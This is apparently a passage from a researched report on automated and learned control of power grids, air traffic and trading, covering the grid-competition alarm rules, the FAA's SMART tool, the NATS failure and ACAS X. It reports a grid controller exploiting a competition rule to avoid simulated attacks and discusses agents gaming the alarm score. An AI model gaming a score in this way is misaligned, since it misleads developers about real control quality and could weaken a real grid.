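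Verification matters most if planners count on the cuts. ESIG (2026), an association of grid engineers, recommends treating the flexibility of large sites as capacity from the start, so that utilities can plan around it. The federal order for PJM, however, barred the backup power it covered from counting as capacity. If a utility has built fewer lines or power stations because a site promised to cut its demand, a missed cut leaves it short of capacity. The utility can still disconnect the site, but software like Conductor is meant to make such an abrupt loss of load unnecessary.

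## Learning agents that run a simulated power grid and must warn their operators

A data centre can relieve an overloaded power line by using less electricity. Grid operators can also relieve it by switching connections in the network to reroute the electricity. RTE, the company that runs the French transmission network, started the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions to encourage research on controllers, called agents, that do this switching, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020). Most entries are learned, although some of the best follow fixed rules. The agents act without approval, but only on a simulated grid. The organisers expect them to advise human operators if they are used on a real one.

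### The simulated grid and the score

The first competition, in 2019, used a grid with 20 lines and 5 generators. The 2020 grid had 59 lines and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) explains the rules of the 2020 competition. The simulator covers one week in 2,016 steps of five minutes. At every step, the agent receives the flow on each line and the power produced and used at each point. It can then do nothing, switch connections or change how much the power stations produce. Switching costs far less than changing production. After acting on a piece of equipment, the agent has to wait before acting on it again.

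A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically. Its power then moves to other lines, which may overload and start a cascade. A program called the opponent makes the task harder by disconnecting heavily loaded lines at random times. The run ends as soon as some consumers lose power.

An agent scores −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting only as long as an agent that does nothing, and 80 for completing the week, with up to 20 more points for lowering the operating cost. The final score is the average over 24 weeks that the entrants have not seen. In 2020 the best agents avoided blackouts, but none earned any points for lowering the operating cost. The organisers' 2019 paper, *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, had reported a similar weakness, an "important gap to optimality".

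### Why switching is hard to search

In the simulator, each line, generator and consumer at a substation connects to one of two busbars, the conductors that join them. Moving some of these connections to the second busbar splits the substation in two, which changes how power flows through the whole network. A substation with $d$ connections has $2^d$ possible arrangements, or $2^{d-1}$ if arrangements that differ only by swapping the two busbars count as one. By the second count, a substation with ten connections has 512 arrangements.

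The 2020 grid had more than 70,000 separate switching actions, so an agent that plans two actions in a row has to choose from about 4.9 billion pairs. It also can't safely consider each substation by itself, because a change at one can overload a line far away.

Production is easier to optimise than the grid's connections. If the connections stay fixed, the flow on each line changes roughly in proportion to the output of each power station. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) use this in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* to turn the choice of output levels into a standard optimisation problem that a computer solves quickly. Switching connections changes the proportions, so the method doesn't work across different arrangements.

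### How the winning agents chose an action

A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both tracks of the 2020 competition. Its agent worked in three stages:

1. Before training, simple rule-based programs cut the list of actions to 1,000.
2. A neural network picked out the most promising actions on the list. The team trained it partly by evolution, varying the network's weights and keeping the versions that kept the grid running longest.
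3. The agent simulated the effect of the leading candidates and took the best one.

All of the top ten agents on both tracks simulated actions before taking them. The simulation can show that an action would overload another line, but it can't show which line the opponent will disconnect next.

How much learning helped depended on the task. On the track that tested whether agents could cope with unfamiliar shares of renewable energy, Baidu's agent scored 51.06, but an agent with no learned part came second with 49.32 by simulating a fixed list of 200 actions. On the track with the opponent, Baidu's agent scored 59.26 and the best rule-based agent scored 41.38. Learning also helped within Huawei's own design, where the rule-based agent scored 40 to 45, a neural network trained to imitate it scored about 40, and further reinforcement learning raised the network's score to nearly 50.

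### A limited budget of alarms

In 2021 the organisers began requiring agents to warn a human operator when they had little confidence in their own actions. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) explain that people can't watch an automated system constantly, and that an operator who stops following events will struggle to take over in an emergency. The organisers also limited how often agents could raise an alarm, because too many alarms would wear out the operator's attention.

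With each alarm, the agent names one of three regions of the grid and uses one unit of an attention budget. The budget holds at most three units and refills at 1.5 units a day, so an agent can raise three alarms in quick succession but must then wait 16 hours for the next.

The ideal alarm comes 35 minutes before a blackout, which should leave the operator time to study the problem and make an informed decision. An alarm in the last 10 minutes is too late to count, and one more than an hour ahead is too early. If $a$ is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout, a valid alarm scores

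$$S = 100\left(1 - \left(\frac{a - 35}{25}\right)^2\right)F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the alarm named the right region and about two-thirds if it did not. (Marot and colleagues print the formula without the square, but every score they list for a valid alarm fits the squared version.) An alarm 20 minutes ahead therefore scores 64 in the right region and about 43 in the wrong one. If an agent raises several valid alarms, only the best one counts.

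In the alarm score, a blackout without a valid alarm counts as −200 and a completed week as 100. The alarm score makes up 30 per cent of the total, so one unwarned blackout in 24 weeks lowers the total by about 4 points compared with a completed week. Second place finished 0.8 points ahead of third.

These rules have two weaknesses. A perfectly timed alarm followed by a blackout earns the same alarm score as a week with no blackout, so only the other 70 per cent of the total score discourages an agent from failing on purpose. Marot and colleagues looked for deliberate failures in the weeks that the two best agents did not complete and found no sign of them. The only penalty for a false alarm is the budget it uses, so an agent has little reason to save its last unit for a real emergency unless it expects one.

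### What the alarms achieved

The competition attracted 100 participants. The agent xd_silly won with 57.45 points, ahead of SupremaciaChina with 47.63. Each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks and had a blackout in the other eight. The table shows the best alarm before each agent's eight blackouts. The alarm's score indicates whether it named the right region.

| Alarm before blackout | Region | Alarm score | xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
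|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | does not count | −200 | 0 | 1 |
| 45 minutes | wrong | 56 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 minutes | wrong | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 minutes | right | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 35 minutes | wrong | 67 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 minutes | wrong | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | wrong | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | does not count | −200 | 3 | 3 |

Nine of the 16 blackouts had a valid alarm, but only one of those nine alarms identified the right region. Guessing among three regions would be right about a third of the time. In a real control room, an operator given the wrong region could spend much of the 35 minutes studying the wrong part of the network.

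Most of the late alarms followed the loss of an important high-voltage line. The grid then collapsed within minutes, so a valid alarm would have had to come before the line was lost. The alarm that came 75 minutes ahead was too early because SupremaciaChina had used up its budget and could not repeat the warning nearer the time. Some of the good timing was luck, since in two of the weeks both agents had run out of budget and would probably have raised another alarm if they could.

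The winner, xd_silly, searched up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would clear the overload. SupremaciaChina raised alarms more readily in response to any overload, using rules and a learned estimate of whether an alarm was appropriate. On average, xd_silly raised 0.63 alarms a day and SupremaciaChina raised 0.78, which comes to roughly 80 and 105 alarms over the time each kept its grid running. An operator would have had to look into about 17 of xd_silly's alarms for every blackout it usefully predicted, and about 26 of SupremaciaChina's. Some of the other alarms may still have been reasonable, since an agent can lack confidence and then succeed. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

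### Why a better agent can be harder to supervise

Marot and colleagues then tried two fixed alarm rules on two simpler agents, one that did nothing and one that simulated many corrective actions. The first rule raised an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second rule also simulated the loss of each vulnerable line in advance. Neither agent completed any of the 24 month-long scenarios, so there were 24 failures to predict for each agent.

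| Alarm rule | Failures predicted, agent that does nothing | Failures predicted, agent that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Current overloads | 14 | 10 |
| Current overloads and simulated line losses | 21 | 13 |

An uncorrected overload on a weakened grid is very likely to cause a blackout, so the rule is usually right about the agent that does nothing. The other agent clears many overloads by itself, so alarms about them waste the alarm budget, and its remaining failures have more complicated causes. A more capable controller may therefore fail less often but with less warning. Marot and colleagues suggest that a learned alarm would predict these failures better.

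The competition had no human operators, and an alarm changed nothing on the simulated grid. The results show how well the agents predicted their own failures, but not whether 35 minutes is long enough for an operator to prevent one.

### Alerts and the AI4REALNET project

The 2023 competition replaced alarms about regions with alerts about individual lines. An agent was supposed to raise an alert if it expected that it could not cope with losing that line. These alerts are more useful for the sudden collapses in the table because they can come before the line fails.

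AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, has continued the work on warnings. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to AIODP's *AI4REALNET*, and its partners include RTE, the grid operator TenneT, two national railways and the Portuguese air traffic service. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) describe AINETUS, a platform that combines the simulated grid with learned agents, an operator's screen and an alarm function. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that anyone can now use the software.

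AINETUS shows recommendations to operators, who assess them before acting. The project also studies more independent controllers. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an official summary of work up to September 2025, lists three levels: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full control by a trustworthy AI. By then the project had defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures, and had written protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. The summary gives no results from operators.

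Timing is central to the project's account of human control. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect in 15 minutes and a power station needs 10 minutes to change its output, the operator has five minutes to choose. If the assistant takes three minutes to explain its recommendation, the operator has two left. Mussi and colleagues accept that regulators increasingly require human oversight, but they consider it an open question how far such oversight is feasible.

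### The 2026 grid competition

AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* announced three contests for 2026, one for each type of network. In *Flatland-rl*, Egli (2026) invited entries for the railway contest, in which agents reschedule trains after unexpected disruptions. In the power contest, operating cost made up 80 per cent of the score and the use of renewable energy 20 per cent, with no points for alarms.

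Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered a controller that completed 189 of the 208 simulated weeks in the final test, on a grid with 186 lines and 62 generators. The controller is close to fixed-rule automation because people wrote its decision rule, though they used training data to set its thresholds and choose its list of switching actions. It simulates the ten minutes after each candidate action and compares the overloads, wasted renewable energy and changes in production. In 99 per cent of cases it decided in under 0.8 seconds, which is fast enough for five-minute steps.

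Earlier versions had learned parts, but these brought no measurable gain. A network that proposed extra actions improved the score by an amount too small for the test to detect, and one that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. The team also trained models to predict which candidate action would keep the grid running 40 to 200 steps after the loss of a line, but these models did only slightly better than chance. Krame Kadurha and colleagues say these findings apply only to the models they tried. Others are still developing learned switching. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), for example, adapts the approach of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games.

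The controller also exploits a rule of the competition. The opponent cancels an attack in a region if any line it could attack there is already out of service, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each of the three regions. In the team's own tests over 764 weeks, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. The number of weeks completed rose only from 679 to 706, so most of the controller's success did not depend on this tactic.

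The tactic could be harmful on a real grid. Disconnecting one line in a region doesn't stop a storm from damaging others there, and the grid would have fewer spare routes when another line failed. Krame Kadurha and colleagues designed the tactic deliberately and explain it openly. A learned agent might find something similar by trial and error, and its developers could mistake the higher score for better control.

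### From the simulator to a control room

Simulation is a good way to compare controllers under the same conditions and to find failures that nobody could safely cause on a real grid. In the 2026 team's tests, a controller that did nothing completed 152 of the 764 weeks and the full controller completed 706, which is strong evidence that the full controller's actions help on this simulated grid. The 2021 agents had blackouts in a third of their weeks, but that doesn't imply a similar rate on a real grid, because the opponent in the simulation disconnected a line about once a day.

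The simulator also makes the task easier by giving one agent a complete picture of the grid at every step and control over all of it. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) point out in *MARL2Grid-TR* that control of real grids is often decentralised and that earlier work had mostly neglected this, so they built a benchmark with several agents.

For day-to-day switching, prior approval seems more practical here than in Google's data centres, where the cooling controller makes 288 decisions a day. The agent that won the 2021 competition acted only about 23 times a week, so an operator would approve three or four actions a day. Prior approval is harder in emergencies, because an overloaded line in that competition disconnected after about 15 minutes, and the grid sometimes collapsed sooner.

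No grid operator appears to let a learned agent switch a transmission network without approval. In 2021 Marot and colleagues, several of whom worked at RTE, did not expect purely autonomous agents "any time soon". Mussi and colleagues report that engineers still mostly find solutions by hand and check them in a simulator. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), from AI4REALNET, describes having agents recommend actions to operators as a way to avoid full automation. The 2020 organisers had also expected agents to be used first as advisers in industry. They compared this to Google's cooling program, although that program had already moved from advice to direct control.

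Direct control may come first on local networks. NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability* describes a German project developing prototype AI controllers that could reduce solar output on low-voltage lines when necessary. The project used measurements from an industrial estate but tested the control in simulation. Many local operators first need to install more meters, because they know little about the state of individual lines.

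The US research institute EPRI is working with more than 25 organisations, including PJM and NERC, on ways to judge whether an AI system is ready for grid operations. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that they plan to define levels of autonomy and the safeguards for each use.

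## Air traffic: planning advice, manual fallback and collision avoidance

In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, began using SMART, a learned program that forecasts congestion and suggests flight changes to human planners, often hours before take-off. British air traffic control relies on a fixed-rule program that processes flight plans without human approval. When that program failed in August 2023, engineers had about four hours to repair it before the stored plans ran out. Collision-avoidance equipment on an airliner has less than a minute to work, and pilots must follow its commands even if an air traffic controller contradicts them.

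### How SMART's suggestions reach air traffic control

According to the FAA's pre-launch fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the SMART tool analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and the state of the airspace to predict where too many flights will need the same space. It uses about 200 data streams, including the number of air traffic controllers on duty.

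Suppose 38 flights are scheduled to cross a block of airspace between 4 and 5 PM, and the block can normally take 40 an hour. If a storm cuts that to 25, 13 flights have to fly around the area or leave at another time. A planner who knows this at noon can spread the changes over many flights. By 4 PM, some will already be in the air, with fewer routes open to them.

Better weather forecasts can also free airspace. The FAA now closes large rectangles around bad weather, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely use (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, citing a government fact sheet). SMART predicts how a storm will move, so planners can close less space for less time.

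Each of SMART's suggestions passes through three groups of people. Specialists in Washington study the system's output and forward recommendations to the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. The command centre sends them to individual air traffic control facilities, where local managers can "accept or pass on" them, in the FAA's words quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. Controllers still keep aircraft apart by the usual methods, with separate equipment. A suggestion therefore needs human approval before it is used, and there is time for this when the plan is made hours ahead.

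### Results from the first fifty days

SMART began operating on 21 September at the three large airports around Washington and expanded to all 22 of the country's en-route control centres on 10 November. By then, according to the FAA, it had helped reroute 180 flights and saved each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

The savings total 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons of fuel, from fewer than four flights a day. The FAA's announcement did not compare the new routes with a control group, and the published figures don't show how many suggestions staff rejected or whether rerouted flights delayed others. The agency's best example is a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. That route is far from Washington, so the trial apparently extended beyond its official area.

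FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress another example on 1 December. A storm had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport had to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around the storm. The FAA could check this by running SMART on only the data available that morning and comparing its forecast with the storm's actual path.

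At the same hearing, Bedford said that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, which use it to find better routes for the plans they file. The FAA had planned 90 days of validation but expanded the tool after 50. Bedford said this was because airlines and others had asked to try it on more routes. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that a member of Congress pressed him for the benchmarks that had justified the expansion. He named none, but replied that a safety officer was working with the project and that SMART was separate from the equipment in towers and control centres.

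### Objections from lawmakers and staff

The union that represents American air traffic controllers has not endorsed SMART. It said in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not comment on the tool's effects on staff. Airlines for America, the trade group for the large airlines, welcomed SMART.

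On 9 October more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives asked the FAA to suspend the trial. In their letter (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they complained that they had seen no safety evaluation. They wrote that several unnamed sources had told them frontline staff heard of the launch only days ahead or not at all. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that officials say employees were trained before the national expansion. Both accounts could be true if the FAA trained the specialists in Washington but not the staff at the facilities that receive the suggestions.

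The lawmakers also asked how SMART would perform in severe weather or an equipment failure, and who would be responsible if one of its suggestions contributed to an accident (AVweb, *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*). Days later, House Democrats who feared that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information" asked Congress's audit office to find out whether the FAA had measurable standards for the tool's safety and reliability (MeriTalk, *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*).

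Hallucination, or making up facts, is mainly a problem of generative models such as chatbots. Davis reports that SMART uses predictive machine learning instead, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". This addresses the worry about invented facts, but the model can still make bad forecasts. A forecast that places a storm fifty miles from where it turns up will look as convincing on the screen as a correct one.

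The direct danger to aircraft seems small, because air traffic controllers keep flights apart whatever route SMART suggests. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. A bad suggestion could still harm safety indirectly by sending too many flights into one short-staffed area at once.

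### What would show that staff really review the suggestions

Officials stress that people make the decisions, and they could demonstrate this by publishing how often people refuse the software's advice. NASA has done so for a different rerouting tool, which it tested with the FAA and three airlines in Texas. In the 2025 financial year the tool found 3,870 flights around Houston that might benefit from another route. The airlines approved 62 per cent of them and turned down the other 1,470 or so. But the approval rate doesn't show whether anyone caught a mistake, because an airline may refuse a good route for its own reasons, such as a crew's working hours.

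An approval rate can hide poor review. Suppose SMART makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 rest on a bad forecast. Managers at one facility accept 90 per cent of the sound suggestions and 90 per cent of the flawed ones, or 900 in total. Managers at another also accept 90 per cent of the sound suggestions but only 20 per cent of the flawed ones, or 830 in total. The approval rates are 90 and 83 per cent, which look much alike, yet the first facility let 90 flawed suggestions through and the second only 20. If $p_s$ is the share of sound suggestions that reviewers accept and $p_f$ the share of flawed ones, the useful measure is

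$$p_s - p_f$$

which is zero at the first facility and 0.7 at the second. At zero, the managers could toss a weighted coin and do as well.

To measure this, the FAA has to know which suggestions were flawed. It could replay past days on a training system, where the weather is on record, and include some suggestions based on a deliberately wrong forecast. On live traffic, it could record managers' reasons for each refusal and compare what later happened on the routes they accepted and refused. Representative Don Beyer has made a similar request, asking for feedback from air traffic controllers and "independently verified testing" (FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*).

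Three groups of reviewers also offer less protection than they seem to if all three look at the same forecast. The local managers add most when they have information that SMART lacks, such as a pilot's report of turbulence or their own weather radar. Reviewers may also check a tool less once they trust it, even if that trust is justified. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines were sceptical of an earlier tool by the same company, Air Space Intelligence, but an airline manager told OPB (*The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, 2026) that they came round fairly quickly.

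### One flight plan that stopped Britain's main and backup systems

If SMART stopped, planners could presumably return to the methods they used in August. Britain's fallback was much harder to manage when its flight-plan system failed on 28 August 2023, a public holiday.

Airlines flying in Europe file their plans with Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which passes each plan to the countries on the route. At NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over Britain, a program extracts the British part of the route and sends it to the system that air traffic controllers use. People wrote all the program's rules, and nobody approves individual plans. NATS's preliminary report and the final report of the Independent Review (2024), which Jeff Halliwell chaired for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, explain how one plan stopped the program.

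The flight was going from Los Angeles to Paris across Britain. The program had to match two versions of the flight plan: the airline's original list of waypoints (named positions on the route) and a longer list in which Eurocontrol had added the points between them.

1. It used the longer list to find where the flight would enter and leave British airspace.
2. It looked for the exit point in the airline's list. The point wasn't there, and the airline had no duty to include it.
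3. It tried the points just after the exit, one by one, until it found a name that was also in the airline's list. The name was DVL.
4. In the longer list, this DVL was Deauville, in northern France. In the airline's list, DVL was Devils Lake, in North Dakota, which the flight would pass hours before it reached Britain.
5. The flight now appeared to leave Britain before it entered. The program could not extract a British section from that, so it reported a critical error and shut itself down.

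The backup then took over, received the same plan and shut down too. All this took less than 20 seconds. Like Amazon's spare Enactors in 2025, the backup didn't help because it ran the same code on the same data as the main system.

The plan was valid, since different places may share a waypoint name. The program had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without this combination occurring, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it. Shutting down protected air traffic controllers from a wrong route that could mislead them, but setting that one plan aside for a person to examine and processing the rest would have protected them equally well.

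### How much work people can take over

Air traffic controllers kept track of every aircraft. The British system held four hours of flight plans that it had already processed, and staff could enter about 60 new ones an hour by hand. The automatic system handles several hundred an hour.

If $a$ plans arrive each hour and staff can enter $m$, the number waiting after $t$ hours is

$$(a - m)\,t$$

If 400 flight plans arrive each hour and staff enter 60, 680 are waiting after two hours. To keep up, NATS would have needed almost seven times as many trained people, available at a few hours' notice on a public holiday. Instead, it kept aircraft safe by allowing far fewer flights. The Independent Review estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers.

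Engineers had four hours to fix the failure before the stored plans ran out, and they missed that deadline. The on-call engineer first tried to fix it remotely, then took about an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart, which didn't work. NATS did not ask the program's supplier, Frequentis, for help until more than four hours after the failure. Frequentis then found the cause in the logs fairly quickly, and automatic processing resumed that afternoon. Calling Frequentis earlier would probably have helped passengers more than adding any realistic number of staff to enter flight plans by hand.

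The United States had its own failure on 13 November 2026, three days after SMART went nationwide. Bedford told Congress that a contractor's technician had tried to set up a router in Arkansas without realising that the main fibre-optic line was faulty. Forcing the change through caused "a cascading event on a backup copper line" and flooded the network with signals, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. If Bedford's account is right, the backup line was too closely connected to the main system to be protected from its faults.

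The FAA stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours, and cancelled flights affected an estimated 1.5 million passengers, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. Officials and Air Space Intelligence deny that SMART was involved, and the technical explanation supports them. House Democrats have nevertheless asked what would take over if SMART failed. For now, it would probably be the older traffic-flow system, but the FAA plans to replace it with new software from the same company. Planners who have used SMART for several years may also find it hard to go back to drawing rectangles around storms.

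### Überlingen and the rule that pilots obey the equipment

Air traffic controllers prevent almost all dangerous encounters by planning ahead and keeping aircraft apart. For the few that remain, airliners carry equipment that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend. TCAS II, the version in general use since the 1990s, follows decision rules that people wrote by hand.

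On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, with part of his equipment out of service for maintenance. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Russian crew received a command to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, and the DHL crew received one to descend. The DHL crew obeyed TCAS, but the Russian crew kept following the controller's instruction. Both planes descended, and 36 seconds after the TCAS commands they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

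The German accident investigators' report (2004) found that the rules on conflicting instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision avoidance system's command even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. While they do so, the controller must not try to change their flight path.

TCAS commands take priority over an air traffic controller's instructions partly because the controller's radar picture may be several seconds old and the instructions have to travel by voice. More importantly, the two aircraft's units exchange messages so that one commands a climb and the other a descent, which protects the aircraft only if both crews comply. In Zurich, the controller had no display of the TCAS commands, and nobody told him about them in time to correct his instruction. One crew overrode the equipment, which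 removed the protection for both aircraft, although human override is usually a safeguard.

Pilots still carry out the manoeuvre on most airliners, but in practice they have to treat the equipment's advice as a command. They have about five seconds to respond, which is too short to work out whether the advice is right, and they may refuse only in exceptional cases, such as when the manoeuvre would itself endanger the aircraft. Any real review therefore has to take place before the equipment enters service.

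### How ACAS X works out its advice in advance

ACAS X is a newer family of collision-avoidance systems that the FAA sponsored and MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped develop. ACAS Xa is for large aircraft and ACAS Xu is for drones. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the approach. Engineers specify how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be, rather than writing rules for each type of encounter as they did for earlier systems. A computer then works out the best action for every situation and stores the results in a table.

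A state describes an encounter at one moment. In the vertical version, it consists of the height difference between the two aircraft, how fast each is climbing or descending, the time until they are dangerously close horizontally, and the command now in force. The actions are to stay silent or to give a command, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The penalty is very high for a near collision and low for an alert, with extra penalties for strengthening or reversing an earlier command. Without a penalty for alerts, the system would interrupt pilots constantly, and they might stop trusting it.

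The computer fills in the table by dynamic programming, a method that starts at the end of the encounter and works backwards. With no time left, the cost of a state is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically and 0 if they are not. For a state $s$ with $k$ seconds left, the lowest expected cost is

$$J_k(s) = \min_a \left[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J_{k-1}(s') \right]$$

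Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the encounter is in state $s'$ a second later. These probabilities allow for a pilot who responds late and for another aircraft that changes course. The computer works out the costs with one second left, then uses them to work out those with two seconds left, and so on. It does not have to search whole sequences of actions, because $J_{k-1}$ already includes the best choices from the next second onwards.

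Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 0.01 to an alert and 1 to a collision, and chooses the action with the lower expected penalty. In one encounter, the risk of collision is 3 per cent if the system waits another second, even with the best commands after that, and 0.2 per cent if it commands a climb now. Leaving out penalties for any later alerts, the expected penalty is 0.03 for waiting and $0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012$ for the climb, so the system commands the climb. If the risk from waiting were only 0.8 per cent, the expected penalty for waiting would be 0.008 and the system would wait.

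In flight, the equipment can't determine the exact state because its sensors are imprecise. Each second, it assigns a probability to every state that fits the readings, looks up the penalty for each action in those states, and picks the action with the lowest average penalty. Looking up penalties in a table takes far less computing than solving the problem in flight, and engineers can examine and test the table before it goes into an aircraft.

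ACAS X falls between fixed-rule automation and a learned controller. People chose the penalties and wrote the model of how aircraft move, and the table never changes in flight. But a computer calculated the decisions in the table, and the developers adjusted the penalties after testing the system in large numbers of simulated encounters based on radar records. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in such simulations ACAS X was safer than TCAS and gave fewer unnecessary alerts, though this result depends on the simulated encounters resembling real ones.

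A computed table can also contain mistakes. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved which commands keep two aircraft apart if the pilot responds as expected and the other aircraft flies straight. They compared an early version of the ACAS X table with their proof and found states in which its command could allow a collision. Some of these commands may have been reasonable choices, because the table minimises an average penalty and so accepts a small risk to avoid many alerts.

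### What formal verification has proved about the neural networks

The table for drones took up about 2 gigabytes, too much for some certified aircraft computers. Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. This version is a learned controller because its developers fitted it to the table. A network fills the gaps between its training examples, and it might give a bad command in a situation nobody has simulated.

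*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that can rule out such surprises for a whole range of inputs. The researchers applied it to 45 networks with 300 internal units each. Each unit adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once the units passing on zero are known, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve easily. But 300 units allow $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex leaves most units undecided while it looks for an input that would break a given rule, and considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to. If it finds no such input, the rule holds for every input in the range.

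One rule was that the network must not report that the way is clear if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this rule for all the networks to which it applied. For a second rule, Reluplex found a counterexample, an input that made the network break the rule, and for a third it ran out of time. Engineers can use a counterexample to correct the network before anyone flies with it.

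A proof of this kind covers one decision by one network, so it doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other. That also depends on the next commands, the pilot's response and the other aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) dealt with part of this in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* by calculating every path that an encounter could take under a network's commands, given limits on how the aircraft could move. Within those limits, they proved that some networks modelled on ACAS X would never allow a near collision. When they loosened the limits, they found potentially dangerous encounters. The method can allow for pilot delays and sensor errors, but only up to the sizes that engineers assume.

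The computer's arithmetic is another weak point. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) built inputs that fooled verified networks by using tiny rounding errors the verifier had ignored. They tested image classifiers rather than collision avoidance systems, but aircraft computers also round numbers.

No airline is known to use a neural-network version of ACAS X. In Europe, its approval would fall mainly under aviation safety law, not the general AI law. A regulator would need to check that the proof's assumptions match real flying, in which crews sometimes respond late or, as at Überlingen, do the opposite of what the equipment commands.

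## The 2010 flash crash, Knight Capital and the limits placed on trading programs

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, although the trading programs involved were apparently working as their owners intended. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the brokerage firm Knight Capital spent 45 minutes making trades that no customer had requested, and the firm lost over $460 million. Both events involved programs that followed fixed rules and placed orders without anyone approving each one. Fast traders keep their programs secret, so some of those active in 2010 may also have used models fitted to data, but the official account of the crash doesn't depend on any learned behaviour.

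### Order books and market makers

An exchange keeps the standing offers to buy and sell in an order book, ranked by price. Suppose the best offers to buy a stock are for 300 shares at $10.00 and 500 shares at $9.90. Someone who sells 600 shares at once gets $10.00 for the first 300 and $9.90 for the rest, and the next seller can get no more than $9.90. Much of a market's liquidity, its supply of standing offers, comes from market makers, who offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They keep their holdings small because prices may fall before they can resell, so they can absorb only so much sudden selling.

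### The sale that began the 2010 crash

The main account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, an academic study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, contains much of the same narrative.

At 2:32 PM New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Regulators did not name the seller, but it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

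The company used a program that breaks a large sale into small orders. According to the CFTC, a client can set up such a program with a few clicks, choosing for example the largest share of trading volume it may account for. This one aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. If $V_{n-1}$ is the volume in one minute, the program's sales in the next are

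$$q_n = 0.09\,V_{n-1}$$

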